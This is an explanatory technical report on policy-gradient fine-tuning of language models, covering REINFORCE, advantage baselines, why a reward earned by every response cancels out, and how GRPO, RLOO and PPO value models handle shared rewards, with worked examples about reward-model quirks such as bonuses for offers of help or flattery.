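# Within-batch reward variance and advantage baselines in policy-gradient fine-tuning

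## How does policy-gradient fine-tuning turn rewards into changes in a model?

Policy-gradient fine-tuning is a family of reinforcement-learning methods for changing how a language model responds to prompts, after it has learned to predict text. The model writes several responses, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, without anyone writing a correct answer for the model to copy. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

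The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the rewards come from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many early efforts built on proximal policy optimization (PPO) because OpenAI was understood to have used a variant of it. A later method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is popular for training models to reason. Both methods build on REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that is enough to explain how a reward changes a model.

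### The policy

A language model does not hold one fixed answer to a prompt. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), each time computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and drawing one at random. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it drew gives the probability of the complete response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

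Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_l$ its $l$-th token, $y_{<l}$ the tokens before that one, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, often billions of numbers. In reinforcement learning, $\pi_\theta$ is called a policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) defines it as a map from a prompt to a distribution over complete responses, and this report uses the word in that sense from here on. Because the reward usually arrives once, for the whole response, treating the whole response as one action is simpler than treating every token as a separate action, as much of the older literature does.

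A model is a probability distribution over possible answers, and training can change those probabilities. If a model is asked the same question a hundred times, perhaps thirty of the answers will end by offering further help. Fine-tuning can raise that number to sixty or lower it to three.

### Where the rewards come from

In RLHF the score comes from a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. The usual loss, which He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *RewardExplainer*, is

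$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two scores enters the loss. A score of 3.2 therefore means little on its own, while a gap does have a meaning: a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted 62% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response.

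The other common source of rewards is an automatic checker, a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one or runs the code written for a programming task. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses this kind of reward, a correct-or-incorrect signal that arrives at the end of the response. The update rule is the same for both sources because it uses only the number assigned to each response, regardless of how that number was produced.

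Training aims to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, the average score over prompts from the training set and responses from the current policy. RLHF usually subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, normally the model before reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) scale the penalty by a coefficient $\lambda$; at $\lambda = 0$, the objective is just the expected reward.

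### One training step

At the start of each step, the training program draws some prompts from its dataset and samples several responses to each from the current policy. The responses to one prompt form a group, and the groups together form the batch.

Next, the reward model or checker scores every response. The program then subtracts a baseline from each score, a reference value for what the policy tends to earn on that prompt. What remains is the advantage, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) writes as

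$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - b(x)$$

A reward of 2 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 1, giving an advantage of $+1$, but poor on a prompt where it usually gets 3, giving an advantage of $-1$. Methods differ in how they compute the baseline $b(x)$; a simple choice is the average reward of the group.

In the last step, the optimizer adjusts the parameters slightly to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The updated policy then generates a new batch, and the cycle repeats. A training run can go through thousands of batches or more.

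### The REINFORCE gradient

The direction of the update comes from one equation:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\Big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The left side is the gradient of the expected reward, which gives, for each parameter, how fast $J$ would change if that parameter increased slightly. On the right, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from the dataset and responses $y$ sampled from the current policy. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ points in the direction in parameter space that most quickly makes that response more likely. The advantage $A(x,y)$ is a number that multiplies this vector, changing its length and, if negative, reversing its direction.

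The derivation is short. The expected reward on a prompt is a sum over all possible responses, each contributing its probability times its reward. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities and leaves the rewards alone, so

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(x,y) = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The sum over every possible response is too large to compute directly. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and substituting this into the sum weights each term by the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The sum is then an average over responses from the policy, so a sample of responses is enough to estimate it. Replacing $R$ with $A$ leaves that average unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. The logarithm also corrects for how often the policy samples each response.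 A response with a tenth of the probability appears a tenth as often, but the same small change in its probability changes the logarithm ten times as much.

In practice the optimizer uses the average over the $N$ responses in the batch,

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \hat g$$

with a small learning rate $\alpha$. This is an estimate, and a different batch from the same policy would have given a somewhat different one.

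The logarithm of a product is a sum, so $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ splits into one term per token, and basic REINFORCE multiplies every term by the same advantage. If a response contains an excellent explanation, a clumsy second paragraph and a closing offer of help, and its advantage is positive, the update pushes up the probability of all three. A single response isn't enough to tell which part earned the reward. Separating the effect of the offer from the rest requires comparing many responses, some with the offer and some without.

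*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) gave the name REINFORCE to a class of learning rules for small neural networks with random outputs. Each weight changes by $\alpha(r - b)e$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ is the reward, $b$ is the "reinforcement baseline" and $e$ is the "characteristic eligibility", which in modern notation is the gradient of the log-probability. The simplest case is a unit that outputs 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, where $p$ is a logistic function of one adjustable number. Its eligibility is the output minus $p$. At $p = 0.9$, the eligibility is $+0.1$ for an output of 1 and $-0.9$ for an output of 0, so for the same advantage, $r - b$, the rarer output moves the adjustable number nine times as far.

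Williams proved that the average update under such a rule never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, and that it is proportional to the gradient of expected reward when all weights share one learning rate. The proof requires the baseline to be independent of the output, given the input and the weights. It gives no reason to prefer one such baseline over another, but Williams reported a general belief that subtracting an estimate of the upcoming reward worked better than subtracting nothing. PPO and GRPO keep the core of the rule and add, among other changes, limits on how far one batch can move the policy.

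### Features, frequency and sensitivity

The equation applies to whole responses, but people who worry about a reward model tend to worry about particular habits, such as flattery, padding or a stock closing line. A feature is any such property of a response. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) calls this an "attribute" and defines it as a plain-language description together with a yes-or-no classifier that can be applied to any text. Two numbers matter for each feature.

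The frequency, $p$, is the share of the policy's responses that have the feature, and it changes during training. The sensitivity, $\delta$, is how much adding the feature to a response changes the reward, with everything else held fixed. It is a property of the reward model and does not depend on how often the policy produces the feature.

Measuring $p$ mostly involves counting, but $\delta$ is harder to measure. Comparing the average reward of responses with and without the feature gives a misleading estimate when the feature is correlated with something else that affects the reward. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's scores. The true effect should be about zero, but the comparison of averages gave a negative effect that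 grew with the number of typos, because typos lowered the reward.

The better method is to have a language model rewrite each response so that only the feature changes, score both versions with the reward model, and average the differences over many pairs to estimate $\delta$. But rewriters make other changes too. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a typo-ridden review that began with a vowel scored $-7.6$. A rewrite that didn't begin with a vowel scored $-5.6$, which looks like a 2-point penalty for the vowel, but the rewriter had also fixed the typos without being asked. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the rewrite to restore the feature, then compare the two rewritten versions. The second rewrite also scored $-5.6$, so the apparent effect vanished. This correction relies on the rewriter making the same kinds of unintended change in both directions.

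Adding a feature where it is missing and removing it where it is present can also give different results, so He and colleagues test both. They train a model to name behaviours that explain a reward model's scores, then add each behaviour to the lower-scoring response of a pair and remove it from the higher-scoring one. Their best version named behaviours that passed both tests only about 48% of the time.

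A reward model's sensitivity to lists is also an average over a set of prompts, so it depends on what users are asking. For Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, Wang and colleagues found that formatting a response as a list changed the reward by 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. With those reservations, $\delta$ is a usable number, and one can measure it before training.

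### A running example

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to any response that ends with an offer of further help. Its designers did not intend this, and the offer does nothing for the quality of the answer. The reward is then

$$R(x,y) = c(x) + 0.5\,f(y) + \varepsilon$$

where $c(x)$ is a level that depends only on the prompt, $f(y)$ is 1 if the response ends with the offer and 0 if it does not, and $\varepsilon$ collects everything else that makes one response to a prompt score differently from another. Let $\varepsilon$ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let it be unrelated to the offer. The sensitivity is $\delta = 0.5$, half a standard deviation of the rest. If $\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve, a response with the offer outscores one without it about 64% of the time.

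Real reward models have quirks of this size. For prompts asking for help with Python errors, Wang and colleagues found that ending a response with the exact phrase "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by 0.96, 0.93 and 0.88 with three different rewriters. The phrase made no difference to the judgments of the language model they used to assess quality.

Each training step uses 1,024 responses, 8 to each of 128 prompts. Two published runs use 2,048. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains a safety classifier with GRPO, uses 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, and *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses 8 responses to each of 256 prompts. Both set the learning rate at one millionth, so no single step changes the model much.

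Here is one invented group of eight, on a prompt where $c(x) = 0$. The group's average reward, 0.25, serves as the baseline.

| Response | Ends with the offer? | Everything else ($\varepsilon$) | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.65 |
| 2 | yes | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| 3 | yes | 1.3 | 1.8 | +1.55 |
| 4 | no | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.35 |
| 5 | yes | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.45 |
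| 6 | no | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.95 |
| 7 | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.35 |
| 8 | yes | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.55 |

Responses 2 and 8 end with the offer and receive the extra 0.5, but their advantages are still negative, so the update makes them less likely, including the offer. Responses 1 and 7 lack the offer and become more likely. The offer becomes more likely only as a net effect across the batch, because the four responses with it have an average advantage of $+0.325$ and the four without it average $-0.325$. Of that 0.65 gap, 0.5 is the sensitivity and 0.15 is chance, since the responses with the offer happened to be slightly better in other ways.

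Half of the responses in this group include the offer. A policy that makes the offer 1% of the time would produce about ten such responses in the whole batch of 1,024, and most groups would contain none. At 99%, about ten responses would lack the offer. The reward model is the same in all these cases and the sensitivity stays at 0.5, so these two factors alone don't determine whether the model learns to make the offer.

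## Why does a reward that every response earns teach the model nothing?

Suppose every response from the policy in the running example now ends with an offer of further help. The reward model still adds 0.5 for the offer, so every response gets the same bonus. Here are four responses to one prompt, scored with and without that bonus, using the group's average reward as the baseline.

| Response | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
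| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | +1 | 2.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Adding 0.5 to every reward raises the average from 1 to 1.5, so the advantages and the update stay the same. A bonus of 50 would also leave them unchanged.

This arithmetic relies on subtracting the group's average, but the result holds without a baseline. With raw rewards, the average update to the policy would still be zero if every response earned the same reward.

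### The proof

Fix a prompt $x$. Whatever the parameters are, the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1$$

The right side never changes, so its gradient is zero, and the gradient of the left side must be zero too:

$$\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

In other words, training can only move probability from some responses to others. The identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which also gave the REINFORCE gradient, turns this sum into an average over responses from the policy:

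$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

Now add a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to the prompt. The expected gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R + c(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] + c(x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

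The constant comes out of the average because it is the same for every response, and the average it multiplies is zero.

Williams gave a version of this argument in the 1992 paper, and Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fit it into about three lines. It is still easy to overlook. Weaver and Tao point to a 1998 analysis in which Marbach and Tsitsiklis wrote that any baseline other than the average reward would introduce a bias proportional to its difference from that average, but missed that the constant of proportionality is zero, so there is no bias.

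The same identity holds for each token. *KL for a KL* (2026) shows that the probabilities over the vocabulary sum to one at every point in a response, so making one token more likely takes probability away from the others.

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, put the result another way. Because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, the policy gradient for a prompt is a covariance:

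$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathrm{Cov}\big(R(x,y),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and a reward that does not vary has no covariance with anything.

If every response has a feature, the sensitivity $\delta$ to it becomes part of $c(x)$. The reward for the feature may still vary between responses. For example, a reward model might add 0.7 for a warm offer of help and 0.3 for a curt one. The shared part still cancels, and the remaining difference favours warm offers. The policy learns which kind of offer to make but gets no information about whether to make one.

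### What the constant may depend on

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could add 0.5 to every response to a coding question and 3 to every response to a request for a poem, and both would cancel. But the constant cannot depend on the sampled response, because then it could not be taken outside the average. A bonus that only half of the responses to a prompt earn therefore does not cancel. In the extreme case, where each response's own reward is its baseline, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

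According to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a baseline may depend only on the prompt and on anything that is independent of the sampled response once the prompt is fixed. The paper's method predicts the baseline from the model's internal activations, including those produced while the model writes a response. To meet this condition, the method samples two responses to each prompt and uses the activations from each one to predict the baseline for the other.

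The group average breaks this rule slightly because it includes the response's own reward. Han and Hu show that this only multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, which is three quarters for a group of four, and does not change its direction.

The proof also assumes that the responses come from the policy being updated. In large training systems, one program generates responses and another computes gradients, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Weighting each response by the ratio of the two probabilities corrects for this and keeps the average at zero. But engineers often cap the ratio so that a few responses don't dominate the batch. Han and Hu show that the average is then generally no longer zero, so a constant reward can change the policy unless a baseline removes it first.

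### Expected direction and noise

Individual updates can be nonzero even when their average is zero. For example, suppose a policy picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. One adjustable number, the logit, sets these probabilities, and raising it makes A more likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit is $+0.2$ when the policy picks A and $-0.8$ when it picks B.

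Let both options earn a reward of 1, with no baseline. Each update then makes whichever option the policy happened to pick more likely. The average and variance of the gradient are

$$0.8(0.2) + 0.2(-0.8) = 0, \qquad 0.8(0.2)^2 + 0.2(-0.8)^2 = 0.16$$

The expected update is zero, but a single update has a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging over a batch of 1,024 reduces the standard deviation to 0.0125, so the model still makes small random movements in response to a reward that carries no information. The variance grows with the square of the reward, so a constant reward of 10 would raise it from 0.16 to 16. Subtracting a baseline equal to the reward makes every update exactly zero.

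Noise matters more when there is something to learn. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 2. The table compares several baselines with these rewards and with both raised by 10.

| Rewards (A, B) | Baseline | Gradient if A | Gradient if B | Average | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | none | +0.2 | −1.6 | −0.16 | 0.52 |
| 11, 12 | none | +2.2 | −9.6 | −0.16 | 22.28 |
| 1, 2 | 1.2 (average reward) | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 | 0.06 |
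| 1, 2 | 1.8 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |

The average update is $-0.16$ in every row, which moves the policy towards B. Without a baseline, four out of five updates go towards A, the worse option, and the average favors B only because the rarer updates from sampling B are larger. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the average but multiplies the variance by 43.

According to Williams, if rewards are always positive and there is no baseline, a two-option policy like this one follows a biased random walk and has some chance of settling permanently on the worse option. With any baseline between the two rewards, every update moves the policy towards the better option.

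Baselines are used for this reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares them to control variates in statistics, which reduce the noise in an estimate without changing its expected value. According to Weaver and Tao, Sutton experimented with subtracting a comparison value in 1984 and proposed the average reward as a natural choice, and Williams proved in 1988 that a baseline adds no bias. In 1990 Dayan found the baseline that minimizes the variance for a two-option policy. It weights each option's reward by the probability of the other option, which here gives $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$, the baseline in the last row of the table.

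Dayan's baseline is harder to estimate than the average reward, and Williams judged that it gave only a slight gain in speed in the simulations. The gap between the two baselines may be larger for language models. Han and Hu argue that the average reward may be far from the best choice for these models, because longer responses tend to have larger gradients and length tends to correlate with reward.

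### Penalties cancel too

The proof holds whether $c(x)$ is positive or negative. Suppose every response opens with flattery, and a developer subtracts 3 points for it. The four responses that would have scored 2, 1, 0 and 1 now score $-1$, $-2$, $-3$ and $-2$. Their average is $-2$, and their advantages are $+1$, $0$, $-1$ and $0$, as before. The first response becomes more likely, including its flattery. The penalty cannot remove the flattery, because no response in the batch avoided it and scored better.

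Dropping the baseline would not help. Every reward would then be negative, so training would push down every sampled response, but the probability taken from each one would go to other responses that also flatter the user.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a related problem. Its method samples low-reward outputs to make them rarer. One early idea was to apply REINFORCE to those samples, with their own average reward as the baseline, but this would have raised the probability of "bad-but-not-the-worst" outputs.

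A higher baseline, such as the average reward of the model's ordinary responses, avoids this by giving most of the bad samples negative advantages. This works only because the bad samples come from a different distribution than the policy, so their log-probability gradients don't average to zero. If the samples had come from the policy, raising the baseline would have changed the noise in the update but not its expected direction.

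If an automatic checker gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, a group of eight correct answers and a group of eight wrong answers both have advantages of zero. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two failures, one on easy problems that the model always solves and the other on hard problems that it never solves. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) points out that the second is common early in training, because the model still gets most problems wrong. Changing the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to $-100$ would leave the advantages in those groups at zero.

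### The KL-regularized optimum

There is another way to ask what a reward will do to a model, which is to skip the training process and work out the best possible policy. With a KL penalty, that policy has a simple formula. Papers usually write the penalty's coefficient as $\beta$, which plays the same role as the $\lambda$ used earlier. The objective for one prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) R(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

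where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by differentiating with respect to each probability, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. The result is that $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ must equal $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + R(x,y)/\beta$ plus a number that is the same for every response. Exponentiating gives

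$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y')/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence for each response.

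Adding $c(x)$ to every reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to several other penalties on distance from the reference model.

A reward that every response earns changes neither the optimum nor the policy gradient. For the optimum, "every response" means every response the reference model could produce, however unlikely, while for a training step it means only the responses in the batch.

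Suppose the reference model flatters the user in all but one response in a billion. The penalty for flattery is 5, $\beta$ is 0.2, and the rest of the reward doesn't depend on flattery. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a response without flattery by $e^{5/0.2} = e^{25}$, about 72 billion. This raises the odds from one in a billion to about 72 to 1, so the optimal policy avoids flattery about 98.6% of the time.

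If one response in a billion lacks flattery, and that frequency stays the same throughout training, a run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 responses each has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of sampling even one such response. If it samples none, every response receives the same penalty, and subtracting the group average as the baseline cancels that penalty in every update. More samples would not help much at first, because even the exact expected gradient weights responses without flattery by their current probability of one in a billion.

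The KL penalty doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones either. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, where the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training with a KL penalty approaches the Bayesian answer as training converges, but that in practice the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early.

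Sampling from the reference model can help estimate properties of the optimum without training all the way to it. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the optimum's value on a prompt this way, using an average over the reference model's responses, and argues that the estimate is accurate under realistic conditions. In the flattery example, though, nearly all of that average comes from one response in a billion, which a sample of a few thousand would almost certainly miss.

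## Do PPO, GRPO and other methods treat a shared reward differently?

Most policy-gradient methods for language models compute advantages in one general form, which Chang and colleagues write as $A = (R - b)/s$, where $b$ is the baseline and $s$ is a scale that many methods leave at 1. The methods differ in how they set $b$ and $s$. For a bonus that every response earns, this choice mostly affects how noisy the updates are. The expected update from the bonus is nearly always zero, with exceptions caused by an inaccurate value model or by how the code handles response length.

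The table covers the earlier case where every response ends with the offer of help and earns the extra 0.5. It gives the baseline for response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses and a batch of $N$, and how much of the 0.5 is left in the advantage.

| Method | Baseline | What is left of the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No baseline | $0$ | +0.5 |
| Moving average | $b_k = (1-\eta)\,b_{k-1} + \eta\,\bar R_{k-1}$ | up to +0.5 at first, then shrinking to 0 |
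| Batch mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$ | 0 |
| RLOO | $\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$ | 0 |
| Group mean | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$ | 0 |
| GRPO | group mean, then division by the group's standard deviation | 0 |
| PPO | $V(s_t)$, a learned prediction at each token $t$ | 0 once the value model predicts the bonus |

The moving-average baseline carries over rewards from earlier training steps. $\bar R_{k-1}$ is the average reward at the previous step, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the baseline adapts. If $\eta = 0.1$ and the baseline starts without the bonus, the bonus adds 0.5 to the advantage at the first step, 0.17 after ten more steps and 0.003 after fifty. Chang and colleagues keep a separate average for each cluster of similar prompts and update it only after updating the policy, so the average never includes the rewards it is subtracted from.

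The batch-mean, RLOO and group-mean baselines remove a shared bonus immediately, because every reward they average includes it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but a shared bonus doesn't change that.

### Including a response in its own baseline

RLOO compares each response with the average of the others, while a plain group mean also includes the response's own reward. The group mean is one part own reward and $G-1$ parts the average of the others, so

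$$R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\right)$$

The bracket on the right is the RLOO advantage. Its baseline does not depend on response $i$, so its expected update is the true policy gradient. Subtracting the group mean therefore gives the same expected update multiplied by $1 - 1/G$, the factor that Han and Hu found. For groups of eight, this factor is 7/8. In the running example's group of eight, response 3 scored 1.8 and the other seven averaged 0.029, so RLOO would give response 3 an advantage of 1.77. Multiplying that by 7/8 gives 1.55, the advantage in the earlier table.

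*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) both work through this algebra and note that the learning rate can absorb the factor. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the factor, and *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows that dividing RLOO advantages by their own standard deviation gives exactly the GRPO advantages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind."

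The factor of $1 - 1/G$ holds for unfiltered groups. Some training programs discard groups in which all the rewards are equal, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the advantages in the remaining groups are biased, with or without the division. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, any group of eight that remains after filtering contains at least one correct answer, so its mean reward is at least 0.125, far above the true average of 0.01. A shared bonus still cancels in such a group because it is added to every reward.

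### PPO and its value model

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a way to make several updates from each batch, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change any probability too much. The clipping has no effect until the policy starts to move away from the one that generated the responses. PPO's baseline matters more for a shared bonus. It comes from a second network, called the value model or critic, which takes the prompt and the tokens generated so far, together called the state $s_t$, and predicts the final reward.

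PPO usually turns these predictions into advantages with generalised advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. With the discount factor set to 1, as is common for language models, the formula is

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^{l}\, u_{t+l}, \qquad u_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is zero until the last token if the reward model scores only complete responses. The value after the last token is zero. $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the KL coefficient of the same name. Each $u_t$ measures how much token $t$ changed the predicted reward. At $\lambda = 0$, a token gets credit only for its own change. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $R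 - V(s_t)$.

If every response earns the 0.5 bonus, an accurate value model includes it in its prediction from before the first token, and keeps including it as the response grows, because every possible continuation earns it. The bonus therefore never changes the prediction from one token to the next, so no token gets credit for it along the way. At the last token, the reward of 0.5 arrives and the predicted 0.5 drops out, for a net change of zero. This is true for any $\lambda$.

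A value model needs time to learn to predict the bonus. If its initial predictions leave out the bonus and $\lambda = 1$, every token of every response gets an extra advantage of $+0.5$, just as with no baseline. This error adds noise to the update but doesn't change its expected value, because the prediction doesn't depend on the token whose probability the update changes. As training continues, the squared-error loss pulls the prediction up towards the average reward, and the extra advantage fades.

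Some developers train the value model in advance to avoid the noisy period. *T1* (2026) trains a 122-billion-parameter policy with a value model of the same size. Before the main run, it makes a full pass over one dataset and keeps only the resulting value model. During the main run, it computes advantages from predictions made before the value model has trained on the current batch, so those predictions can't depend on the batch's rewards.

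With $\lambda$ below 1, a lagging value model can bias the update as well as add noise. Suppose again that it predicts nothing for the bonus. The bonus then causes a prediction error only at the last token, which adds $0.5\lambda^n$ to the advantage of a token $n$ tokens earlier. Suppose also that at some point in a response the policy can either wrap up, finishing 20 tokens later, or add a paragraph and finish 100 tokens later. At the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, the choice to wrap up gets an extra $+0.18$ and the choice to continue gets $+0.003$. The expected update therefore favours the shorter response, even though both earn the same bonus. If the value model overestimated the bonus, the update would favour the longer one. This agrees with the general result of Schulman and colleagues in 2015 that an inaccurate value model introduces no bias at $\lambda = 1$ but can at smaller values.

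Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, saw a related error in practice. As is common, they started the value model as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores, and its predictions rise as a response nears its end. The early tokens accumulated credit for that rise, and the policy's responses became much shorter. The rewards came from an automatic checker with no obvious bias about length, so Yuan and colleagues attributed the shortening to the value model. They trained the value model on responses from a fixed policy before the main run, and used $\lambda = 1$ for its training targets. Together the two changes raised the score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0.

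A copied reward model would also be wrong about the offer in the running example, because nothing would lead it to add the 0.5 before the offer appears, even if the policy is certain to make one.

### Credit for a feature that is still undecided

Now suppose only half of the responses make the offer, and the first word of the last sentence determines whether a response does. Until that word, an accurate value model predicts 0.25 for the bonus, since half of the continuations will earn it. The prediction then rises to 0.5 or falls to 0. At $\lambda = 0$, the bonus contributes $+0.25$ or $-0.25$ to that word's advantage and nothing to any other token's.

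At $\lambda = 1$ the tokens before the deciding word also receive $+0.25$ or $-0.25$, depending on how the response turned out. These average to zero because the earlier tokens had no influence on the choice. The tokens after the deciding word receive zero. A group mean would give every token about $+0.25$ in a response with the offer and about $-0.25$ in a response without it. On average both methods push the policy towards making the offer, but PPO can do so with less noise in the other tokens.

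This advantage depends on the value model's estimate changing correctly at the moment of decision. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stopping responses to mathematics problems at several points, sampling many continuations from each point to estimate the true chance of success, and comparing the changes in that estimate with those the value model predicted. The value model predicted the direction of the change correctly 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no better than chance. In one response, a false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the estimated chance of success by 0.992, while the value model predicted a rise of 0.036.

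According to Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, value models do learn to tell good responses from bad ones, but their predictions stay too flat within a response. Part of the cause is the training loss. When the reward comes at the end, every token in a response has the same target, $R$. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{mean}_t\big[(R - v_t)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}_t(v_t) + (R - \bar v)^2$$

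where $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$, $\bar v$ is the average prediction, and the mean and variance run over the tokens of one response. The variance term penalizes any change in the prediction within the response. When Li and colleagues applied the loss at just three well-separated tokens per response, the prediction error fell by 36% at a point 30% of the way through, and by 11% and 21% at two later points.

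Flat predictions are correct for a bonus that every response earns, so this weakness only matters for features that vary between responses. A value model that predicts 0.25 from start to finish gives every token in a response the same credit at $\lambda = 1$, as a group mean does. Both papers studied correct and incorrect mathematics, though, and a stock closing line may be much easier to predict. Even imperfect value models can be useful. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with a value model needed fewer samples in its tests than methods without one.

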